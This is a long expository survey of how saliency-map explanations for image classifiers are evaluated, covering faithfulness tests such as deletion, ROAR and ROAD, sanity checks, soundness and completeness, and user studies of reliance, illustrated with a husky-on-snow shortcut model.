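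Infidelity does better here. If each change blanks one region, chosen at random, both true maps have an infidelity of exactly 0, so neither model has an advantage. The decoy scores 0.32 on the shortcut model and about 0.007 on the sound model, so it no longer ties with the sound model's true map, though noise could hide a gap that small in a real network. These results depend heavily on which changes are used. If the only change is to blank the whole photo, the decoy also scores 0 on both models, because its values add up to 1, which is exactly how much the score drops.

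All these measures alter the photo, whereas Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, look at other photos. They argue that if "contains a zebra" explains why a model labelled one landscape "savannah", then every other picture with a zebra should get that label too. They call this property sufficiency, though it differs from the measure that DeYoung and colleagues defined. For the shortcut model, "snow is visible" passes because even an empty snowfield scores 0.9 for "husky", while "a dog is visible" fails because the dog on grass scores 0.1. They stress that the result depends on the collection of photos. If every photo showed a dog on snow, both explanations would pass. They also point out that methods like LIME often leave unclear which other inputs an explanation covers, which makes this check hard to apply to a heatmap.

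### Maps for the labels a model rejects

Deletion and insertion tests usually look only at the label the model chose. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, regard this as half of what a proof requires. In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. They treat "the model thinks this photo shows $a$" as the statement, the model's probability $f(x, a)$ as its degree of truth, and the saliency map for label $a$ as the proof. To assess the proof, they keep the top-ranked pixels, grey out the rest, and average the probability of $a$ over every possible number of pixels kept. If that average is $g(a)$, then, leaving aside small thresholds for negligible probabilities,

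$$\text{completeness} = \min\left\{\frac{g(a)}{f(x,a)},\, 1\right\}, \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left\{\frac{f(x,a)}{g(a)},\, 1\right\}.$$

Completeness is low if the model favours a label when shown the whole photo but not when shown only the highlighted pixels. Soundness is low if the model scores a label higher from those pixels alone than from the whole photo.

Soundness is the reason for requiring a map for every label. One network was at least 99% sure that a photo showed a bird, and gave "frog" a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. Gupta and colleagues found a mask that raised the average probability of "frog" to about 0.71, using only pixels from the bird photo and grey pixels. The positions of the grey pixels can also influence the network. If a method can find a high-scoring mask for "frog" this way, finding one for "bird" doesn't show much, and the "bird" map alone wouldn't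 reveal the problem.

In another photo, the model gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. One set of maps reached averages of 0.70 for the desk and 0.29 for the computer. Its completeness was perfect, but its soundness for the computer was about 0.45, because the map's average was more than twice the model's probability. A more heavily smoothed set reached 0.65 and 0.15, which lowered completeness for the desk to 0.97 and raised soundness for the computer to nearly 0.9.

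Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested their own method on 1,000 photos from a ten-label subset of ImageNet. The method searches for a small set of pixels that keeps a label's probability high when a random other photo fills the rest of the image. When they smoothed the map and computed it on a coarse grid, the method scored 0.84 on both completeness and soundness, taking the worst label for each photo. At full resolution, completeness rose to 0.86 but soundness fell to 0.58. Researchers had previously defended smoothing and coarse grids because the maps look more natural to people. This result gives another reason to use them, because they also make it harder to construct a case for a label the model rejected, which means that a feature that makes maps more plausible can sometimes make them more faithful too.

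The experiments also showed that a method can score well on soundness without computing a separate map for each label. An earlier method matched the soundness of 0.84 by computing a map for the top label and reusing it for every other label. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own method, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness did not fall. A high soundness score therefore means little unless the method has tried to find a map that supports each label. They suggest checking this by measuring completeness on the wrong labels, where both versions that reused one map did badly.

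Soundness in this sense is a property of the map, so a map can be sound even when the model's reasoning is not. The shortcut model's true map is an example. Keeping its top one, two and three regions gives scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for "husky", an average of 0.97. The model's own score is 1.0, so for this label the map has a completeness of 0.97 and a soundness of 1. The decoy also has a soundness of 1, but its completeness is only 0.40.

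### Faithful maps that nobody can read

A faithful map explains nothing if nobody can read it correctly, so *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) makes intelligibility a separate requirement.

The hardest cases for this view come from two defenders of faithfulness. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examine text models in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor classifies the text using only those words. Researchers had considered the highlights faithful by construction, since the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could determine the answer and encode it in the positions of the highlights, for example by marking words near the start for one label and near the end for another. A reader would study the words, although their positions carried the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg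 call this a Trojan explanation. A visual equivalent would be a network that crops every husky photo to its left half and every wolf photo to its right half, then classifies each crop by which half it is.

They checked whether this could happen in practice by training a separate classifier on the positions of the highlights, without the words. On film reviews with two labels, it reached 69% accuracy for one model, against 50% for guessing. On news articles with four labels, it reached 41% and 42% for two models, against 25% for guessing. As they say, this does not prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it.

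In another of their cases, a film review mentions Iran and includes the word "disappointed". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It then passes the predictor only "disappointed", which looks like a sensible reason and produces the same label. The predictor did use "disappointed", but a reader who takes that word as the reason for the label is wrong.

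Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is not enough. People also read a story into an explanation, such as "the model summarised the text and then decided", and the explanation is aligned if the model works the way they think it does. They explicitly reject plausibility as the solution, because the person receiving an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. They instead reorder the steps. The model first makes its decision from the full text, the selector then picks words that support that decision, and a final check confirms that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. The highlights can no longer cause the decision, and a reader who takes them as supporting evidence is right.

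This answers the objection by adding a condition, but the condition does not require the model to be sound. Someone who sees the snow highlighted will correctly conclude that the shortcut model relied on snow. The map is faithful and aligned, even though the model's reasoning is bad. A model could also use all the right evidence and have a map that nobody reads correctly. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* goes further and treats a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model. For example, if the explanation shows that a model predicted a student was disengaged because the student did well on a problem, a teacher can tell that something is wrong with the model.

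The objection still has some force in practice, because bad reasoning may in one respect be harder to explain than good reasoning. Snow is an easy shortcut to recognise, but a network might rely on a faint texture that has no name and is barely visible. Its faithful map could baffle everyone, while a sound model's map would show a familiar object. That is a reason to supplement the map with a magnified patch or more examples of the texture, but not to prefer a map that highlights the dog.

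## The view that a good map is one that people can use

Even a faithful map may confuse its readers, so some researchers judge maps by what people can do with them. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps someone do a particular task better than they could without it, so a map that is good for one task may be useless for another.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this view in its most exact form. They describe a task by the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, and a score for each combination. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores a fixed amount in between. The value of an explanation to people is

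$$\Delta = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}},$$

where $B$ is their expected score with or without the explanation. The value is negative if the explanation makes their decisions worse. Faithfulness does not appear in the formula, and Guo and colleagues regard it as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding.

They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the image and the output gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things. People can still gain, because they don't extract all the information in the image. But the proof holds only if the image and the output determine the explanation, and they don't when the viewer doesn't know which model produced the output. The sound model and the shortcut model both give the husky photo a score of 1.0, so even an ideal reasoner could not tell them apart without the map.

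The essay *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* states that an explanation is uninformative in this way, and so has no value, if it is equally likely whichever answer is true. The decoy is equally likely with either husky model, so a viewer who starts out thinking the two models are equally likely will still think so after seeing it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, for example, whereas a machine that sorts post by postal code needs no explanation. They divide evaluations into three levels:

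- **Application-grounded** evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. An important baseline is how much explanations from other people help them.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation uses a simplified task, which lay people can often do. It costs less and suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they are short of time.
- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal stand-in for quality. Localisation scores and deletion tests are of this kind.

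Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal proxies for explanation quality most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation. The evidence that saliency maps meet this condition is weak. Müller's (2024) review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reports that automated scores typically diverge from how well people perform with the maps.

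### Four tasks for users

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, call this learning to "predict the predictor". Their participants first study $K$ images along with the model's outputs and maps, then predict its outputs on new images. The score is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)},$$

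where $f(x)$ is the model's output, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who trained with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who trained on the same images and outputs without maps. A value above 1 means that the maps helped. Colin and colleagues hide the maps during the test, since a map could give away the output without teaching anyone how the model works.

People can succeed at this even if the model is unsound or incorrect, but the map has to be faithful if the model behaves differently from what they expect. Someone who has learned from the shortcut model's true map that snow matters will correctly predict that the model will label an empty snowfield "husky", while someone who has learned from the decoy will not. For the sound model, the decoy would help people almost as much as the true map.

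In a second task, people see an image, an output and a map, and decide whether the output is correct. An unfaithful map can help, like the imaginary highlights that fell on random punctuation whenever the model was wrong. But people tend to accept an output when the evidence looks sensible, so faithful maps help only if the model uses good evidence when it is right and visibly bad evidence when it is wrong. If a model relies on the dog in the image but names the wrong breed, a faithful map will highlight the dog and look reassuring. In *HIVE* (2021), participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong outputs convincing.

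People can also use maps to identify shortcuts, which are irrelevant features that the model relies on. This requires a faithful map and a viewer who knows what is irrelevant. A sound model has no shortcut to find, but a study needs some sound models to reveal false alarms. According to Müller, the evidence that maps help is most consistent for this kind of task. However, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), maps correctly conveyed whether a caption or the rest of the image mattered more only 52% of the time, when chance was 50%.

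Finally, people may have to choose between models. They can use maps to pick the sounder one only if the models differ in soundness and the maps are faithful enough to show the difference.

A viewer who judges the shortcut model only by whether the map looks sensible would get these results:

| Task | With the true map | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for an empty snowfield | Says "husky", which is right | Says "not husky", which is wrong |
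| Judge the output "husky" for the original photo | Doubts it, which is wrong | Accepts it, which is right |
| Find the shortcut | Finds the snow | Misses the snow |
| Choose between the two husky models | Picks the sound model | Has nothing to go on |

The decoy does better on the second task because the shortcut model happens to be right about this photo. People can recognise a husky without help, but a patient looking at a scan may have only the map to rely on.

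### Reliance on sound and unsound models

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, such as accepting a system's advice. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of skin-lesion classification, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that trust should match what the system can do, and that higher trust is not desirable in itself.

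A map's quality therefore shouldn't depend on how sound the model is. A useful map leads people to rely more on a sound model and less on an unsound one, so it can be equally good in both cases. Müller describes two experiments that roughly fit this pattern, in which maps made people less willing to recommend biased models and more willing to recommend normal ones.

Average reliance doesn't measure whether a map helps people tell a sound model from a shortcut model. Suppose people without maps would use either husky model 60% of the time. The decoy raises this to 80% for both models, while the true maps raise it to 80% for the sound model and lower it to 20% for the shortcut model. Average reliance is then 80% with the decoy and 50% with the true maps, so a researcher who looked only at the average would choose the decoy. But the difference in reliance between the two models is 60 percentage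 points with the true maps and 0 with the decoy.

Averages can mislead in real studies too, because when advice is usually correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their average decision. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the result is no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

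Raees and Papangelis define over- and under-reliance by whether each piece of advice is correct, not by whether the model is sound. Rejecting the shortcut model's correct output on the original photo would therefore count as under-reliance, even though the same distrust would protect the viewer when the model labels an empty snowfield a husky. A researcher has to decide whether people are judging a single output or choosing whether to use the model at all.

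### Matching the map to the question

A faithful map may still be unhelpful if it answers a question the user didn't ask. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sorts maps along two axes. The first is the reference frame, which is pointwise for "Why husky?" and contrastive for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". The second is granularity, or how fine the class is, as in "Why husky?" versus "Why dog?".

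The faithful answer depends on the question. Suppose the sound husky model also scores the photo for "shih-tzu", as 0.1 × head + 0.3 × body + 0.1 × snow. Subtracting this from its "husky" score leaves 0.5 × head. The faithful answer to "Why husky?" still marks all three regions, but the faithful answer to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" marks only the head. When a saliency method had no contrastive version, Elisha and colleagues made one by applying the method to the difference between two scores. For a group such as "car", they applied it to the sum of its members' scores.

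The four proposed measures are all variants of the deletion test. Each blacks out the highest-ranked pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and computes the area under a curve of the model's probabilities. Let $f_k(x_\alpha)$ be the probability of class $k$ after removing a share $\alpha$ of the pixels, and $\Delta_k = f_k(x) - f_k(x_\alpha)$ the drop in that probability. A bar denotes the average over a group.

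| Measure | Question | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why class B and not class A? | $f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)$ |
| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | $\tfrac12\big(\Delta_{\text{sports car}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{other cars}}\big)$ |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why car? | $\overline{\Delta}_{\text{cars}}$ |
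| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | $\tfrac12\big(\overline{\Delta}_{\text{cars}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{trucks}}\big)$ |

Higher is better on all four. One weakness of CCS is that its formula doesn't subtract A's initial lead over B. In the experiments, A is the model's top class and B is the runner-up, so A is ahead before any pixels are removed. If A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.2, a map that ranks irrelevant pixels first scores 0.5 at the early steps, even though removing those pixels leaves both values unchanged.

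Elisha and colleagues tested five saliency methods on each of four networks, using three collections of photos. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, ranked first on all four measures in every test. Three of the four researchers had helped to invent it. The ranking of the other methods depended on the measure. For ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet photos, Integrated Gradients scored better than SHAP on the ordinary deletion test (18.45 against 20.29, where lower is better) but worse on all four new measures, including CCS (13.48 against 15.91).

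Most methods scored higher on PGS and CGS than on CCS and CGC. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that groups are easier to explain than single classes, which is doubtful because the formulas measure different quantities. They also found that Iterated Integrated Attributions came only third on an older contrastive measure. They blamed the measure, because the method's maps look focused and contrastive. That goes back to judging maps by eye, which automated measures are supposed to replace.

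No users took part in these tests. Elisha and colleagues leave the usefulness of maps for tasks such as debugging to future work, so it remains to be shown that people do better with a map that matches their question.

### Persuasive maps

A map judged by its effect on people might do well by being persuasive. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. User studies may favour the persuasive kind, and researchers will then copy whatever scored well. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of weighing their content.

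Better accuracy may not show that a map's content helped people. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps over the words, made with LIME, raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Most of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted.

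To guard against maps that merely persuade, researchers can compare real maps with uninformative ones. Colin and colleagues gave one group of participants maps computed from the image alone, without the model, a control they say earlier work lacked. Including unsound models also helps, since a merely persuasive map will raise people's reliance on those too. Herman proposes building the most faithful explanation first and adapting it to the user in a separate step, so that any loss of faithfulness is visible.

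This reply brings back some of the concern with faithfulness, because a map has to convey something about the model to be more useful than the decoy. If a map is useful only because it looks reassuring, the decoy will be just as useful.

### Maps and ordinary test examples

Some critics doubt that maps tell people much that they couldn't learn from ordinary test examples. A map shows what mattered in one image, so it gives little guidance about very different images. An engineer could instead look through the test images for what the model's mistakes have in common. If the shortcut model rejects a husky on grass and accepts an empty snowfield, the engineer has good reason to suspect the snow, even without a map.

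But the test set may not include such photos. If every husky in it stands on snow and it has no empty snowfields, both husky models will label all the huskies correctly, and only the maps will show the difference. LIME, for example, supplies the missing cases by altering photos. Still, no map can reveal a shortcut that doesn't appear in any of the images someone examines, so the critics are right about unfamiliar inputs.

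Maps have also had practical uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was the best on ImageNet at the time.

The forward simulation experiments test the critics' claim fairly directly, because the comparison group studied the same images and outputs without maps. Maps improved people's predictions in two of Colin and colleagues' three tasks, so they can help people more than the examples alone. However, Müller found that maps usually did worse than similar images or prototypes in studies that compared the two kinds of explanation. An engineer with time for only one may do better with well-chosen examples.

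## Whether faithfulness can be measured when the model's reasoning is unknown

Checking whether a map is faithful requires comparing it with what the model relied on, which nobody knows for an ordinary network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. We know what the husky models rely on only because anyone can read their weights.

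Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrow a distinction from psychological testing between valid measures, which measure what they are supposed to, and reliable ones, which give consistent results. Without correct saliency maps to compare against, researchers can't show directly that a measure of faithfulness is valid. They can check whether it is reliable, because an unreliable measure can't be valid, but a reliable measure may still be consistently wrong.

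When a model's reasoning is unknown, researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the image or the model in a way that should have a predictable effect if the saliency map is faithful, then check whether that effect occurs. But the same effect can have other causes.

### Damage from blanking pixels

Deletion tests blank out parts of a photo, leaving grey holes. For a network trained on ordinary photos, the result is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data. The network's score may therefore drop because of the holes themselves, regardless of what they cover.

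Hooker and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photos correctly. When they blanked a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photos with 90% of the pixels blanked at random, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photos, so the original network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

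The damage can affect comparisons between maps because it can depend on where the holes are. Suppose the shortcut husky model had a flaw that sent its score to 0 whenever a grey hole appeared in the middle of the photo, where the dog's head is. The decoy map removes the head first, so the model's score drops from 1.0 to 0 at once, and the map's deletion area is 0.17, down from 0.77 without the flaw. The true map removes the snow first, and its area is still 0.20. The decoy now beats the true map, although the model still classifies intact photos by the snow.

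### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to get rid of this damage by letting a network get used to the holes. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map for every photo in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels of each photo with the average colour. Do this separately for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
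3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set, keeping the original labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the matching test set. The lower the accuracy, the better the saliency method.

They trained five networks for each condition and compared the results with a random ranking of the pixels. On all three photo collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) never beat the random ranking and mostly did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of a photo. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared values, while VarGrad takes the variance across the copies.

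Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that ROAR is unfair to Integrated Gradients, which surprisingly scored worse than guessing. Some methods give negative values to parts of the image that count against a label. A part of a bird that also appears in other species may get a strongly negative value, yet still help a new network recognise the bird. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so these parts stay in the photo until the end. In one of the paper's examples, removing pixels by the size of their value, ignoring its sign, lowered accuracy to 6% below that for random removal. Similarly, when Hooker and colleagues squared the values, which also removes the sign, the three basic methods did slightly better than random.

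Even if the sign is ignored, ROAR has a deeper problem, because it trains a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose every husky in a collection stands on snow and every other dog stands on grass. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the shortcut model's true map takes out the background, and the new network learns to recognise huskies by their heads. Following the decoy map instead takes out the dog, and the new network learns to use the snow. Accuracy stays high both times, so both maps score badly, even though the first is exact. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can hide a good map's effect. They test several levels of removal to detect the sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy of the evidence goes, but in this example that happens only when both the dog and the background are gone, whichever map sets the order of removal.

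A map that ignores the model can even score better on ROAR than a faithful one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with images of two pixels, each black or white at random, where the label is the colour of the first pixel. If the model relies on the second pixel, a faithful map marks that pixel and ROAR removes it, but a new network can still learn the label from the first. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the model, yet it gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing that pixel removes all information about the label.

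The same gap between the data and the model appears in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. Each example was a list of 16 numbers, only 4 of which carried information about the label. A deliberately terrible ranking put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as numbers were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. But all 16 numbers shared a source of noise, and the least-squares model they used gives weight to the 12 uninformative numbers because they help cancel the noise in the other 4. The original model therefore did rely on those 12, so part of the drop without retraining was real, and retraining hid it.

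Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer. This keeps the layers that extract features from the image unchanged from the model that the map explains. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, the method is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, with full retraining, and found that this barely distinguished between saliency methods.

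### When the shape of the mask reveals the label

Retraining can also give a good map a bad score, because the new network can use the positions of the removed pixels as a cue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which the label is the side of the image, left or right, where an object appears. A good map marks the object, so ROAR cuts a hole on that side. The retrained network can still tell the label from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores badly. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already mentioned this cue.

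Rong and colleagues showed that real masks can reveal a lot about a photo's label. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos with ten labels, but gave it only the masks, which show which pixels a map would remove and contain none of the photo itself. With masks from one smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% with the full photos.

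They describe the leak with an identity from information theory. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the photo after removal, and let $I$ stand for the information that two things share. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the label once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself, which is the leak. The third is the information the mask would add once the altered photo is known. If the holes are clearly visible, the photo already shows the mask, so the third term is 0 and the second counts in full. If the holes are well hidden, the last two terms roughly cancel.

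Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), is therefore designed to make the removed pixels hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages. Rong and colleagues trained a detector to find the replaced pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when the fill was a single colour but many more with ROAD.

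The new fill made the results much more consistent. A good saliency method should do well whether researchers remove the most important or the least important pixels first. With a single fill colour and retraining, the rankings of eight methods under the two orders were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). Of the four methods that Rong and colleagues plotted, one came first under one order and last under the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so ROAD leaves out retraining. Testing one saliency method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

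This makes ROAD more reliable, but two tests can agree and both be wrong. Cai and colleagues also object that ROAD replaces the removed pixels with something other than the reference that the saliency method used. For example, a map might show which pixels matter when the image is compared with a black one, while ROAD tests what happens when those pixels are replaced with a blend of their neighbours.

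### A bias towards blurry maps

Both procedures also tend to give better scores to maps whose marked pixels form compact patches. Song and colleagues compared removing scattered random pixels with removing a single random rectangle, neither of which depends on the photo or the model. With half of each bird photo removed, retrained networks were 71% accurate for scattered pixels and 28% accurate for the rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, but a rectangle can cover the whole bird. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a much better explanation, although neither gives any information about the model.

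They then blurred real maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A filter that spreads each bright point over its neighbours did almost as well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an earlier sign of this. Its method scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

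Blurring a noisy map might bring it closer to the truth, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature without adding information. This explanation doesn't work as well for the rectangle, which contains no information about the model to recover. The rectangle result also casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the photo.

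### Randomising the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the photo. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue that a map which explains a model should change when the model does. They tested in two ways whether saliency maps do.

The model randomisation test replaces a trained network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. It compares the saliency map from each stage with the original. The label randomisation test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, because it has learned nothing general about the labels. The test compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

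Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its map of a bird hardly changed when every weight in the network was random, and it resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a model. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison between maps included the signs of the values. With signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to about 0 almost as soon as the model's top layers were randomised. With signs ignored, the maps stayed similar, and the bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation. This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference, so with a black reference the photo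 itself shows through. A viewer may therefore find such a map convincing because it resembles the photo.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of task may have produced these failures. An MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit and an untrained one may respond mostly to it too. Their saliency maps could then look alike even if the saliency method is accurate. ImageNet has a milder version of this problem because many of its photos show a single object in the centre.

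Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image put two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation produced different maps for the two networks on these tasks. For example, its map for the trained network marked only the espresso, while its map for a random network marked both halves. The evidence is mainly example maps that readers judge by eye, which is weaker than a count over many images, but a few clear examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the model.

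That does not make the method safe to use on ordinary photos. If its map of a bird looks the same for a trained network and a random one, nobody can use that map to tell the two networks apart, whatever the reason for the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map which doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging, and they worry that the test, when done carefully, is too easy to pass.

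A saliency method can easily pass the test with wrong maps. A method that swapped the values of the dog and the snow would highlight the snow for the sound husky model and the dog for the shortcut model. It would be wrong about both models, but it would pass because its maps change completely when the model changes. The decoy correctly fails because it is the same for every model. Passing shows that a map depends on the model in some way, but not that it highlights what the model uses.

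### Measures that disagree

If several measures track faithfulness, they should mostly agree on which maps are best. Tomsett and colleagues tested this on a small network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared maps from four saliency methods and an edge detector using three measures: deleting the highest-ranked pixels first, deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first, and correlating each pixel's value on the map with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

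The measures often disagreed. Removing the least important pixels first placed the edge detector among the best methods, even though it uses no information about the network. Removing the most important pixels first roughly reversed the ranking of the saliency methods. Replacing the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which method ranked first. Even a single measure ranked the methods differently from one photo to the next. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every photo and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the highest score was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

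Tomsett and colleagues say that these results come from one network and may not hold elsewhere. They find a plausible cause for part of the disagreement. Painting over the pixels along an edge with an average colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so correctly marking edges adds little to a map's score.

Better engineering can fix a problem like that, but some disagreements would remain even with perfect measurements. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from at least one of the other measures. Their proof uses a model with four features, though three features are enough.

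A third husky model accepts either of two kinds of evidence. It outputs 0.6 if the head is visible, with or without one other region. It outputs 0.9 if the body and the snow are visible without the head, and 1.0 if all three are visible. The body alone or the snow alone gives 0. The table compares three maps, treating each map's highest-ranked region as the highlighted part and blanking one region at a time to measure infidelity.

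| Map (head, body, snow) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head map (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.11 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Spread map (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Snow map (0, 0, 1) | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The head map does better than the snow map on infidelity and sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. It does better than the spread map on sufficiency but worse on infidelity. All these scores are exact, and none is distorted by holes left in the image. The head alone is enough for a score of 0.6, while the snow alone scores 0. But removing the head lowers the score by only 0.1, because the body and the snow make up for it, while removing the snow lowers it by 0.4. Whether the head or the snow is "more important" depends on which of these effects the map is supposed to show.

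Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness leaves this open. It requires a map to be accurate about the model, but a bright region doesn't come with a statement of what it claims. Someone who designs a measure has to fill this in, and they break the task down into three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to set beside the original, such as photos with the top-ranked regions removed, or photos with only those regions kept.
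- **Assessment:** what counts as a good response from the model to each comparison, such as a large drop in the score, or a drop of the size that the map predicts.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results, for instance by averaging them or by computing a correlation.

They rewrite eight existing measures in this form. ROAR falls outside it, because it changes the model as well as the input.

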